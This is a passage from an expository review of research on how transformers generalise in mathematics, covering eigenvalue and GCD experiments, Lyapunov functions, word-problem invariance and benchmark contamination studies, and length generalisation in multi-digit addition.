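If the generator causes such failures, a better generator might prevent them. *Linear algebra with transformers* (Charton, 2021) examined this using eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix M stretches certain directions without turning them, and its eigenvalues are the stretching factors, the numbers λ for which Mv = λv for some non-zero vector v. The obvious training set consists of Wigner matrices, which are symmetric and otherwise filled with independent random numbers. Their eigenvalues follow a roughly semicircular distribution centred on zero.

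Charton kept the task the same but made other kinds of matrices by splitting a random matrix into its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, replacing the eigenvalues with numbers from a distribution he chose, and multiplying the parts back together.

*What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022) compares seven distributions of 5 × 5 matrices. Models trained on Wigner matrices got 100% of new Wigner matrices right, but only 34% to 39% of those with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace eigenvalues, and 5% or less when all the eigenvalues were positive. Models trained on Laplace eigenvalues, which cluster near zero but include occasional large values, scored 100% on all seven types. They also reached 99% on Wigner matrices after 2.7 million training examples, while models trained on Wigner matrices needed 3.6 million.

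Adding variety did not always help. In the 2021 experiments, a model that Charton trained on Wigner matrices of many different scales still got no positive matrices right. Mixing in positive matrices fixed that but left accuracy at 20% to 23% on matrices with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace eigenvalues. A mixture of Wigner and Laplace matrices gave at least 96% accuracy on every test.

Charton argues that these results rule out interpolation between memorised examples, because the model was almost perfect on positive matrices (those with only positive eigenvalues) even though they were rare in training. When the eigenvalues of an 8 × 8 matrix are drawn from a Laplace distribution, each is equally likely to be positive or negative, so only one matrix in 2⁸ = 256 is positive. But with 36 million training examples, the model still saw about 140,000 positive matrices. A training set of positive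 matrices, by contrast, contains no negative eigenvalues. This helps to explain why models trained on both signs could handle positive matrices, while models trained on positive matrices failed on mixed signs.

Charton considered whether Laplace eigenvalues work so well in general because their long tails supply more extreme cases. He tested this on matrix inversion, where the hard cases are matrices close to having no inverse. The training set with uniform eigenvalues contained the fewest such matrices, but models trained on it transferred about as well as the others, so he rejected the explanation.

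### Which divisors a network learns

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers on pairs of numbers drawn evenly from 1 to a million. With numbers written in base 10, the best model got 84.7% of new pairs right. But when Charton tested each GCD from 1 to 100 separately, the model could produce only 13 of them.

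The model could score highly because most random pairs of numbers have a small GCD. The probability that two random numbers have GCD k is about 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for k = 1. The 13 GCDs that the model predicted correctly were products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25, which are divisors it could detect from a number's last digits. For any other GCD, it output the largest of these 13 that divided both inputs, so it gave 5 when the GCD was 15 and 1 when the GCD was 7.

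Charton then changed only the training pairs. Under a log-uniform distribution, one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones, so the model sees many easy cases such as the GCD of 6 and 9. The base-10 model learned 48 of the first 100 GCDs, and its accuracy on evenly drawn pairs rose to 97.6%. Also making large GCDs more common raised the count to 65 but lowered accuracy to 94.3%. With the best choices of number base, the count reached 91.

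Giving every GCD from 1 to 100 equal weight in training made the base-10 model's accuracy unstable. It was 81% at one check, 6% at the next and 4% at the one after, while the number of GCDs the model got right stayed roughly constant. The model still could not distinguish pairs with GCD 1 from those with GCD 3, 7 or 19, and gave them all the same answer. In ordinary training that answer was 1, by far the most common of these GCDs. With equal weights, 1 was no more common than the others, and the shared answer changed to 73 within two checks. The model sorted the pairs into much the same groups throughout, so its accuracy was a poor measure of what it had learned.

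### Lyapunov functions

In these studies, a reliable program could solve many of the problems or at least supply their answers. *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) addresses a problem with no known general method. A dynamical system is a set of equations for how quantities change over time, and it is stable if a small disturbance stays small. One way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. For the system x′ = −x, y′ = −y, the function x² + y² works.

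The team worked backwards, drawing a random V and then building a system for which V never increases. If the system simply moved straight down the slope of V, recovering V would require only integration, so they rescaled the downhill motion and added motion along directions in which V stays constant. They also avoided a formula that would have let the model extract the steepness of V directly from the equations.

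A model trained on a million backward-generated polynomial systems solved 73% of a forward-generated set, which was made by sampling systems at random and solving them with an existing solver. If the model had only learned to undo the backward generator, it should have scored close to zero. It scored 35% on a related forward set, where V may also be zero away from the resting point. Adding 300 solved examples of this second kind to the training data raised the first score to 83% and the second to 89%. Only the gain on the first set was transfer, because the added examples were of the same kind as the second set.

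The team then tested the models on random systems with no solutions supplied. On polynomial systems of two to five equations, the mixed model found Lyapunov functions for 10.1%, against 2.1% for the best existing method. Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so the other 89.9% cannot all be counted as failures. On systems of two or three equations, a model trained only on cases that a solver could already solve succeeded on 11.7%, almost the same as the mixed model. A standard solver of the same type succeeded on 1.1%.

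Non-polynomial systems have no general method of solution. A model trained on both kinds of system plus the 300 solved examples succeeded on 12.7% of them. Alfarano and colleagues report no result on these systems for a model trained without the 300 examples, so the examples' effect is unknown. Polynomial systems provide clearer evidence that training on solved cases helps with unsolved ones. When the team added 1,000 of the model's own verified solutions to its training data, its success rate on new random systems rose from 11.7% to 13.5% for systems of up to three equations, and from 9.6% to 11.9% for up to five.

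### How varied the training data must be

A later paper, *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), tested how much variety is enough. It trained transformers to infer a linear function from a few examples in the input. The weights that define each function form a vector, and training used only vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction. When φ was below about 120°, the models handled new functions only inside the trained region, but above that angle they handled functions in every direction.

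*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves that a similar transition occurs in a task where a transformer must find an earlier marker and copy what followed it. A shortcut based on position alone gets every training example right. Gradient training still avoids the shortcut if the data are varied enough, and the required variety increases with the number of possible markers.

Easy examples may matter as much as varied ones, as they did for the GCD. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained by reinforcement learning on problems needing at most four steps also solved problems needing up to eleven. These results come from small models on artificial tasks, where the experimenter can measure variety exactly. Integrals and matrices have no comparable measure, and Charton found by experiment that Laplace eigenvalues were useful.

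## Word problems: changed numbers, changed wording and leaked test questions

Charton generated the problems his networks learned from, so he knew what was in their training data. Large language models are trained on much of the web, which includes many of the tests that researchers would like to give them. Changing a problem slightly is a simple way to find out whether such a model can solve it or has only memorised it. A model is invariant if its answers change only when the mathematics changes. Replacing the name Sophie with Maria should leave the answer the same, but replacing 31 toy blocks with 40 should change it by the amount the calculation requires.

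Tests of invariance differ from tests of extrapolation because the changed problem is meant to be no harder than the original. It needs the same steps, on numbers of about the same size, so a lack of computation can't explain why a model solves a problem about Sophie but fails the same problem about Maria. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) calls it a "flip" when a model answers the original correctly and the variant incorrectly.

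### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested language models on arithmetic and unit conversion. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could count how often each number occurred in the training data. The models were consistently more accurate on questions with common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of terms than on the least frequent tenth.

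Like the integrator that Welleck and colleagues tested, these models applied the same rule unevenly to different numbers. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because common numbers tend to be small or round and therefore easier to calculate with. The correlation between accuracy and frequency may partly reflect this difference in difficulty. The same ambiguity arises when researchers put new numbers into word problems.

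### A fresh copy of a school test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems need only the four basic operations, and 1,319 of them form the test set. By 2024 the best models scored above 95%, but the questions had been online for three years and could have been in the models' training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how much leaked questions had raised such scores. They commissioned GSM1k, 1,205 new problems in the same style that people wrote without help from language models.

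The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and checked the result. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k. Two language models trained only on text from before 2021, which could not have included GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

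Some newer models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models lost accuracy in almost every size and version, while the strongest models of the time lost little or no accuracy. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests they had partly memorised it.

A simple calculation helps to interpret these gaps. Suppose that a model has memorised a share m of the old questions and can solve a share r of any questions by a method that carries over to new ones. If the two are independent, then

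old score = m + (1 − m)r, new score = r, gap = m(1 − r).

Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. If a model solves half of the problems it has not seen, a gap of 6 points means that it had memorised about an eighth of the test. A model that solves 95% of unseen problems could not show a gap of more than 5 points even if it had memorised every question. A small gap in a strong model is therefore weak evidence that its training data were clean. Zhang and colleagues also lean towards this view, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Whether or not the data were clean, the score on the new problems is the better measure of what a model can do.

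### From one question to fifty

A new set of human-written problems is expensive, and it can leak in its turn. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates that a program can fill in repeatedly. In one of the originals, Sophie gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is

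62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

The template replaces the name, the relative and the numbers with variables. The three kinds of toy, x, y and z, each lie between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200. The program keeps only draws for which x + y + z + answer = total. It might draw the name Maria, the relative "cousin", x = 40, y = 25, z = 35 and a total of 220. The new answer is

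220 − (40 + 25 + 35) = 120.

Each template produced 50 questions, which made 50 test sets of 100 questions each. The Apple team ran 25 models on them, with eight worked examples in every prompt. They also made GSM-NoOp, a version that adds a clause that should not affect the answer. The table gives accuracy for some of the models, including two from OpenAI's o1 series, which write long chains of thought before answering.

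| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Further versions included one or two extra clauses that affected the answer, such as a third price band for a phone call. With two extra clauses, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell to 41.8%, while o1-preview's stayed at 94.0%. These problems are longer and harder than the originals, so the drop does not measure whether a model performs equally well on equivalent problems.

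### From a drop in accuracy to "no reasoning"

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduce steps from their training data. Their argument is that someone who understands the question about Sophie's toys turns it into a sum and a subtraction, which don't depend on her name or the particular numbers, so anyone who can solve one version can solve them all. The models solved some versions and failed others, and most did worse on the new versions than on the originals. On this argument, they must have been matching each question to similar ones they had seen.

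In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov re-examined the published scores to check whether the drops were real. If a model has an 88% chance of getting any question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 3.2 points, so a single score of 88 is compatible with a true accuracy several points lower. When they tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. When they compared groups of seven less closely related models, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

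Two of those four significant results look doubtful. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* lists the same score and standard deviation on the new questions for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although their scores on the originals are 50% and 33%. The two Llama3-8b models also share one entry. These may be copying errors. When other researchers later retested Gemma-7b, it showed no significant drop.

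Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the declines are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a pupil either understands a question and gets every version right or doesn't and gets every version wrong, so answers should not be treated as weighted coin tosses. Their data support this objection. If Phi-3.5-mini had always solved the same 82 templates and always failed the other 18, its score would have been identical on all 50 sets. Instead, its score varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, not far below the 3.8 expected from independent coin tosses, so whether it solved a question often depended on which version it received.

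This inconsistency is a failure of invariance, but it could have causes other than pattern matching. Solving a word problem requires choosing the right operations and then carrying them out, and an arithmetic slip lowers the final score just as a misunderstanding does. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people's results would vary very little on such simple questions, but they did not test any people.

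The new numbers also made arithmetic mistakes more likely. The template for Sophie's toys cannot produce the original question, because its permitted ranges start above the original total of 62 and answer of 14. Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect on this template by measuring how often two models made mistakes in plain addition. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, although one template may not represent the other 99. The estimated difference for a Llama model was only 0.8 points.

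Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this objection and checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out in its answers. It got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If a question takes four calculations, the extra errors would lower its score by about 2 points, but its score fell by 8.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and analysed the answers question by question. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so it compares versions of the same question. Eight of the 20 models performed significantly differently on the new questions, before any correction for the number of models tested. The new questions had larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

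They then changed the worked examples in the prompt to see where each of the eight models went wrong. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new questions when it could write a short program and leave the arithmetic to a computer, which suggests that it chose the right operations but calculated badly. Gemma-2b improved when the examples listed the given quantities before the solution, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to which object. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the team found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. The written calculations of Gemma2-9b-it also suggest that it relied on such patterns, since arithmetic errors accounted for only a small part of its drop in accuracy.

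A hundred original questions are too few to detect a change of two or three points, so a non-significant drop does not show that accuracy stayed the same. Even a real drop does not show that the model does not reason. Gemma2-9b-it still solved 79% of questions whose numbers it had probably never seen in that combination, which it could not have done by recalling answers. Its results fit a mixture of memorised questions and a method that works on most new ones but is not reliable.

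### Clauses that should not matter

Ivanova and colleagues found that the drops in accuracy on GSM-NoOp were statistically significant for all 25 models. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, generally did not help.

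One reply is that the clauses are not clearly irrelevant. School problems rarely mention a detail unless it matters, so a reader might suppose that the small kiwis don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this reply. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new clause, meant to be irrelevant, for each of 945 questions. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable solver might take each clause into account, and found only 117 truly irrelevant. On those questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points.

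The result for GPT-4o is the most informative. The replication used the version that was current in 2024, so its losses must have almost disappeared because of the choice of clauses, not better training. But the filter may also have removed clauses that were tempting without being ambiguous, which would make the test easier. For example, it rejected a clause saying that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, although a careful reader would use today's price. The two models used as judges also disagreed often, with one passing 12% of the clauses and the other 36%, though the losses were statistically indistinguishable from zero under either.

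Some of the original errors are hard to explain as reasonable readings of the question. One question gives the current prices of school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is last year's price. GSM-NoOp therefore seems to have measured a mixture of real mistakes and reasonable guesses about what the questioner wanted, and no one can tell the proportions without the data.

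The 2024 scores no longer describe strong models. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, lost 1.3 points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions when it used a chain of thought, and it stopped solving 1.8% of the problems when the details changed. Letting it run code did not make it more robust. Rewording still affects some models on harder problems. *Magenta* (2026) reworded every problem in the 2026 AIME, an American competition for school students, without changing any quantity or answer. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% for a model with 375 billion weights and from 80.0% to 70.0% for one with 7 billion. The AIME has only 30 problems, so these losses amount to one and three problems.

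### Changes that break the method

All these variants keep the method of solution, so a model could pass by memorising methods instead of answers. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed *MATH-Perturb* to distinguish the two. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American competition problems, and had graduate students edit each one twice, changing as little as possible. The original method still works after the simple edit but fails after the hard one. Both edits change the answer, so a model that repeats the memorised answer is always wrong.

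For example, in one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, of which 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three people present in a specific order, and the first and second must be neighbours, as must the second and third. Order now matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten, the first can be either neighbour and the third must be the other neighbour, which gives 20 favourable choices and a probability of 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its errors followed this pattern.

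OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. The fall after hard edits doesn't measure memorisation alone, because those problems were also designed to need more advanced skills and would be harder even for a model with no memorised methods. Huang and colleagues tried to separate the causes by reading 20 errors from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, such as applying the old technique without checking that it still worked. The samples are small, but they show that a model can score well after simple edits and still misjudge when a method applies.

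Simple edits sharply lowered some weaker models' scores on problems they had seen in training. The 279 problems came from both the public training set and the test set of MATH. MetaMath-13B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training set but only 7.3% after simple edits. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after, so its success on the training problems depended almost entirely on having seen them.

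*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found the same pattern in a controlled experiment, which pretrained models on text with between 0 and 3,162 added copies of the MATH test set. The copies raised scores on the original questions, but changing either the wording or the numbers returned accuracy to the level of models that had seen no copies. GPT-4o and o1-mini kept most or all of their accuracy after simple edits, so exact recall can explain little of their performance.

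### Finding leaked questions

Developers can search their own training data for test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on an open family of language models, describes a search for text that overlaps with 208 benchmarks. The highest rate of contamination was 0.026% of documents, in the data for fine-tuning on reasoning. In a collection of 10 million documents, that rate would mean 2,600 contaminated documents, enough to contain a whole test. The search also misses paraphrased or translated questions. The problem may be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination had worsened sharply within a month and had reached base models, which have had only pretraining.

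Researchers without access to a model's training data can instead test whether the model has memorised the questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* to explain a report by other researchers that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random. Random rewards should teach a model nothing about mathematics, and the same training did little for Meta's Llama models.

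Wu and colleagues gave the models only the first part of each problem and let them continue. Given the first 40% of one problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and then solved it. A model can't use mathematical skill to work out the exact wording of a question, so an exact match on a long ending is strong evidence that the question was in the training data. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%. MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from the MATH test set, and the last two sets in the table appeared after Qwen2.5.

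| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

When given only 60% of each question, the Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2% of the LiveMathBench problems.

Random rewards could still bring out memorised answers because the training algorithm removes the incentive to move a token's probability below 0.8 times or above 1.2 times its previous value in one update. For a token with probability 0.5, these limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely, including the tokens of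 a memorised solution, which are already likely. The base model also did badly with the chat format used in training, and much of the apparent gain only brought it back to the score it could already reach without that format.

To test the explanation, they generated arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Contamination is not the only difference between the new problems and the old ones, since long decimal arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics and the team had to use a graded reward rather than marking answers right or wrong. Together with the completion test, the results make a good case that random rewards had mostly brought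 out remembered solutions. They do not count against reinforcement learning in general, because after training with correct rewards the Qwen model did better on the new problems than the best of its 16 attempts before training.

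## Arithmetic: numbers longer than those seen in training

Length generalisation means solving longer instances of a task than any in the training data, and addition has become a popular way to study it. Long additions also avoid the problem of test questions leaking into the training data, since there are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers.

### Adding from right to left

To add 57 and 68 by hand, we first add the units, 7 + 8 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. In the tens column, 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The last carry becomes the hundreds digit, giving 125.

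A language model writes from left to right, so it has to produce the first digit of a sum first. That digit can depend on every digit of the numbers being added. For example, 57 + 42 = 99 but 57 + 43 = 100, so adding 1 to the last digit of the second number changes the first digit of the answer from 9 to 1. The model must therefore work out all the carries before it writes anything.

Many experimenters reverse the digits, which turns 57 + 68 = 125 into 75 + 86 = 521. The model now adds 7 and 8 first and writes 5. For the next digit it needs 5, 6 and the carry, which it can work out from the previous column. The carry from any column is 1 exactly when the digit written there is smaller than the sum of the two input digits. Here 5 is smaller than 7 + 8, so the carry is 1 and the next digit is 2. However long the numbers are, each output digit depends only on the current pair of digits, the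 previous pair and the last digit written.

In addition, each column has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, points out that two-digit sums already include all of them. A network that fails on longer numbers may therefore have been trained on every step it needs.

### Why longer numbers cause errors

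Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that the harder part is finding the right digits. When a model is about to write a digit of a reversed sum of two n-digit numbers, the matching digit of the second number is n tokens before the last token, and the matching digit of the first is 2n + 1 tokens before it. For two-digit numbers these distances are 2 and 5, but for 100-digit numbers they are 100 and 201. A network that has learned only the distances in its training sums will pick the wrong digits in a longer one. The paper's models, trained on up to 10 digits, often summed digits next to the correct ones instead when tested on 11.

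Longer inputs also contain positions that the network was never trained on. Some transformers learn a separate vector for each position. In an experiment in *Rational Transductors* (2026), the training sequences had at most 40 tokens, so the vectors from position 41 onwards kept their random starting values. Accuracy on longer sequences fell to chance.

Attention can also become too diffuse. It gives every token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the right token scores g higher than each of the other m − 1 tokens, its weight is

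1 / (1 + (m − 1) · e^(−g)).

If the right token's attention score exceeds every other token's by g = 5, it gets 78% of the attention weight among the 42 tokens of a 20-digit question, but only 42% among the 202 tokens of a 100-digit one. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) notes that with exact arithmetic and model weights of limited size, the influence of any fixed number of nearby tokens shrinks to zero as the input grows. The paper's theoretical model compensates by multiplying the positional part of nearby tokens' scores by the logarithm of the input length.

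### Scratchpads

An obvious remedy is to let the model write intermediate results in a scratchpad, as people write down carries in long addition. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tried this on parity (deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s) and on short programs that assign values to variables. They first fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models without a scratchpad, on strings of 10 to 21 bits. The models were almost perfect at those lengths but much worse on longer strings of up to 40 bits. Increasing model size from 244 million to 64 billion weights made little difference.

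A scratchpad for parity records the running result after each bit, so 1 1 0 1 becomes 1 0 0 1. Models fine-tuned on these scratchpads still made mistakes on strings longer than those in training, even in the early steps, which suggests that the models were no longer attending to the right bit.

Scratchpads worked much better when the team put a few worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. The team rewrote parity as a story in which people take turns either flipping a coin or leaving it alone. After a few short examples, a model with 128 billion weights could write correct solutions 20 steps long. Each step repeated a person's name and a step number, so the model could keep its place by matching these labels, which may have helped.

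Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, found that a scratchpad helped with addition in small transformers trained from scratch, but not with any of their five other mathematical and reasoning tasks. Even with a scratchpad, the results depended on how the transformer represented the order of its tokens.

### Position encodings

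A position encoding is how a transformer represents the order of tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared four encodings, and no encoding, on ten tasks. They trained the transformers on lengths up to 20 and tested them on lengths up to 40.

- **Absolute encoding** adds a vector for each position to the token in that position.
- **Rotary encoding (RoPE)**, which is common in current language models, rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that their match depends on the distance between tokens.
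- **ALiBi** lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance.
- **T5's relative bias** learns an adjustment for each distance and treats all distances above a threshold alike.

Transformers with no positional encoding (NoPE) ranked best overall. T5's bias came close, ALiBi was in the middle, and rotary and absolute encodings did poorly. A GPT-style transformer can work without a positional encoding because its attention is causal. If attention is spread evenly, the first token has a weight of 1/t at position t, and the network can compute the position from that weight.

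Rotary encodings may work poorly on longer numbers because, as the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, these require rotations never used in training. ALiBi may work poorly because it favours nearby tokens, while addition needs digits from far back.

But absolute encodings did better than NoPE in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024), where all positions occurred in training. The paper points out that Kazemnejad's team trained absolute encodings only on early positions, so the later ones were new in the test. A common way to cover all positions is to start short training examples at random positions. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) draws random fractional positions instead, and reports better results on longer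 inputs.

Familiar positions are not enough for addition, however. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, found that neither NoPE nor absolute encoding with random starting positions extended well to longer sums. This may be because the distances between matching digits always change in a longer sum, and unfamiliar distances can reduce accuracy even when every position is familiar. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25, keeping every input at 256 tokens so that no position was new. Accuracy still fell at other delays, most with rotary encoding and least with NoPE.

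### Labels that line up the digits

If the problem is finding the matching digits, a label on each column should help. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used index hints, which are letters written before the digits. The sum 42 + 39 = 81 becomes

a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1.

The network can find the digits that belong together by looking for the same letter instead of counting back. The team combined these hints with reversed digits, randomised positions and FIRE, an encoding that learns how attention should depend on relative distance. A model with 25 million weights, trained on sums of up to 40 digits, got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right in the best of ten runs. Four earlier projects had reached at most 1.5 times their training length. Without the hints, no encoding worked well on sums longer than those in training. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry, so carrying was not the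 main difficulty.

Index hints double the input length and make the model write the letters too. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, put the same information into the position encoding. Their Abacus embeddings number the digits within each number, starting from the units, so digits with the same place value get the same position vector. During training, the numbering starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so the model learns positions up to about 120 although no input number has more than 20 digits. After a day of training on a single graphics processor, the best models reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums and could also add some 120-digit numbers. McLeish and colleagues reported averages over three runs instead of the best run.

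Cho and colleagues developed a similar method, called position coupling. It pads numbers with zeros and reverses the answer, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 049 = 2070. If the random starting number is 6, the digits of 653 get positions 6, 7 and 8, and so do the digits of 049. The answer digits 2, 0, 7 and 0 get positions 8, 7, 6 and 5, so every units digit has position 8. They also prove that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can add numbers whose length is exponential in the size of its vectors.

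The table gives the longest sums that each method could handle.

| Training sums | Index hints with FIRE | Position coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 digits | 10 digits | 70 digits |
| Up to 20 digits | 25 digits | 135 digits |
| Up to 30 digits | 45 digits | 200 digits |
| Up to 40 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits |

The figures for position coupling are lengths at which median accuracy was above 95%, and 200 digits was the longest length tested. Both methods worked on longer sums when the training sums were longer. With position coupling, models with one to five layers did about equally well, and six-layer models did slightly worse, perhaps because a larger network can learn shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths.

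### Repeated layers and self-made examples

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times, much as a person adding by hand repeats the same procedure in every column. McLeish and colleagues combined looping with Abacus embeddings and a connection that feeds the original input into every layer. Average accuracy on sums beyond the training range, up to 100 digits, rose from 92.9% to 99.1%. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) varies the number of repetitions with the length of the problem. Training this way requires the correct number of steps for each example, which ordinary pairs of questions and answers do not contain.

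Another approach leaves the transformer and its encoding unchanged. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model first learned reversed addition from 2 million correct examples with 1 to 16 digits. It then answered 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, trained on its own answers, and repeated the process with 18 digits, 19 digits and so on, reaching near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits. Nobody supplied the answers to the longer sums, but the model trained on such sums along the way, so it extended its method by one digit per round rather than generalising from 16 digits to 100 in a single step.

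### Success that depends on the random seed

The ten runs by Zhou, Alon and colleagues used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and added perfectly up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. McLeish and colleagues describe some runs as near-perfect at 100 digits and others as having 0% accuracy at 90 digits. In another test, with three sets of starting weights and five data orders, changing only the order also made a large difference, although some starting weights gave good results with almost any order. Using a model ten times larger did not reduce the variation, and standard methods of limiting the weights reduced it only slightly.

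These runs are a practical example of the plus and quus problem, since the networks gave the same answers to sums of up to 40 digits but different answers to longer ones.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) traces similar variation to its cause in a simpler task. All of its two-layer transformers sorted lists perfectly at the trained lengths. When the experimenters removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the rest fell to around zero. Only the networks that needed the second layer could sort longer lists. The random starting weights determined which method each network learned.

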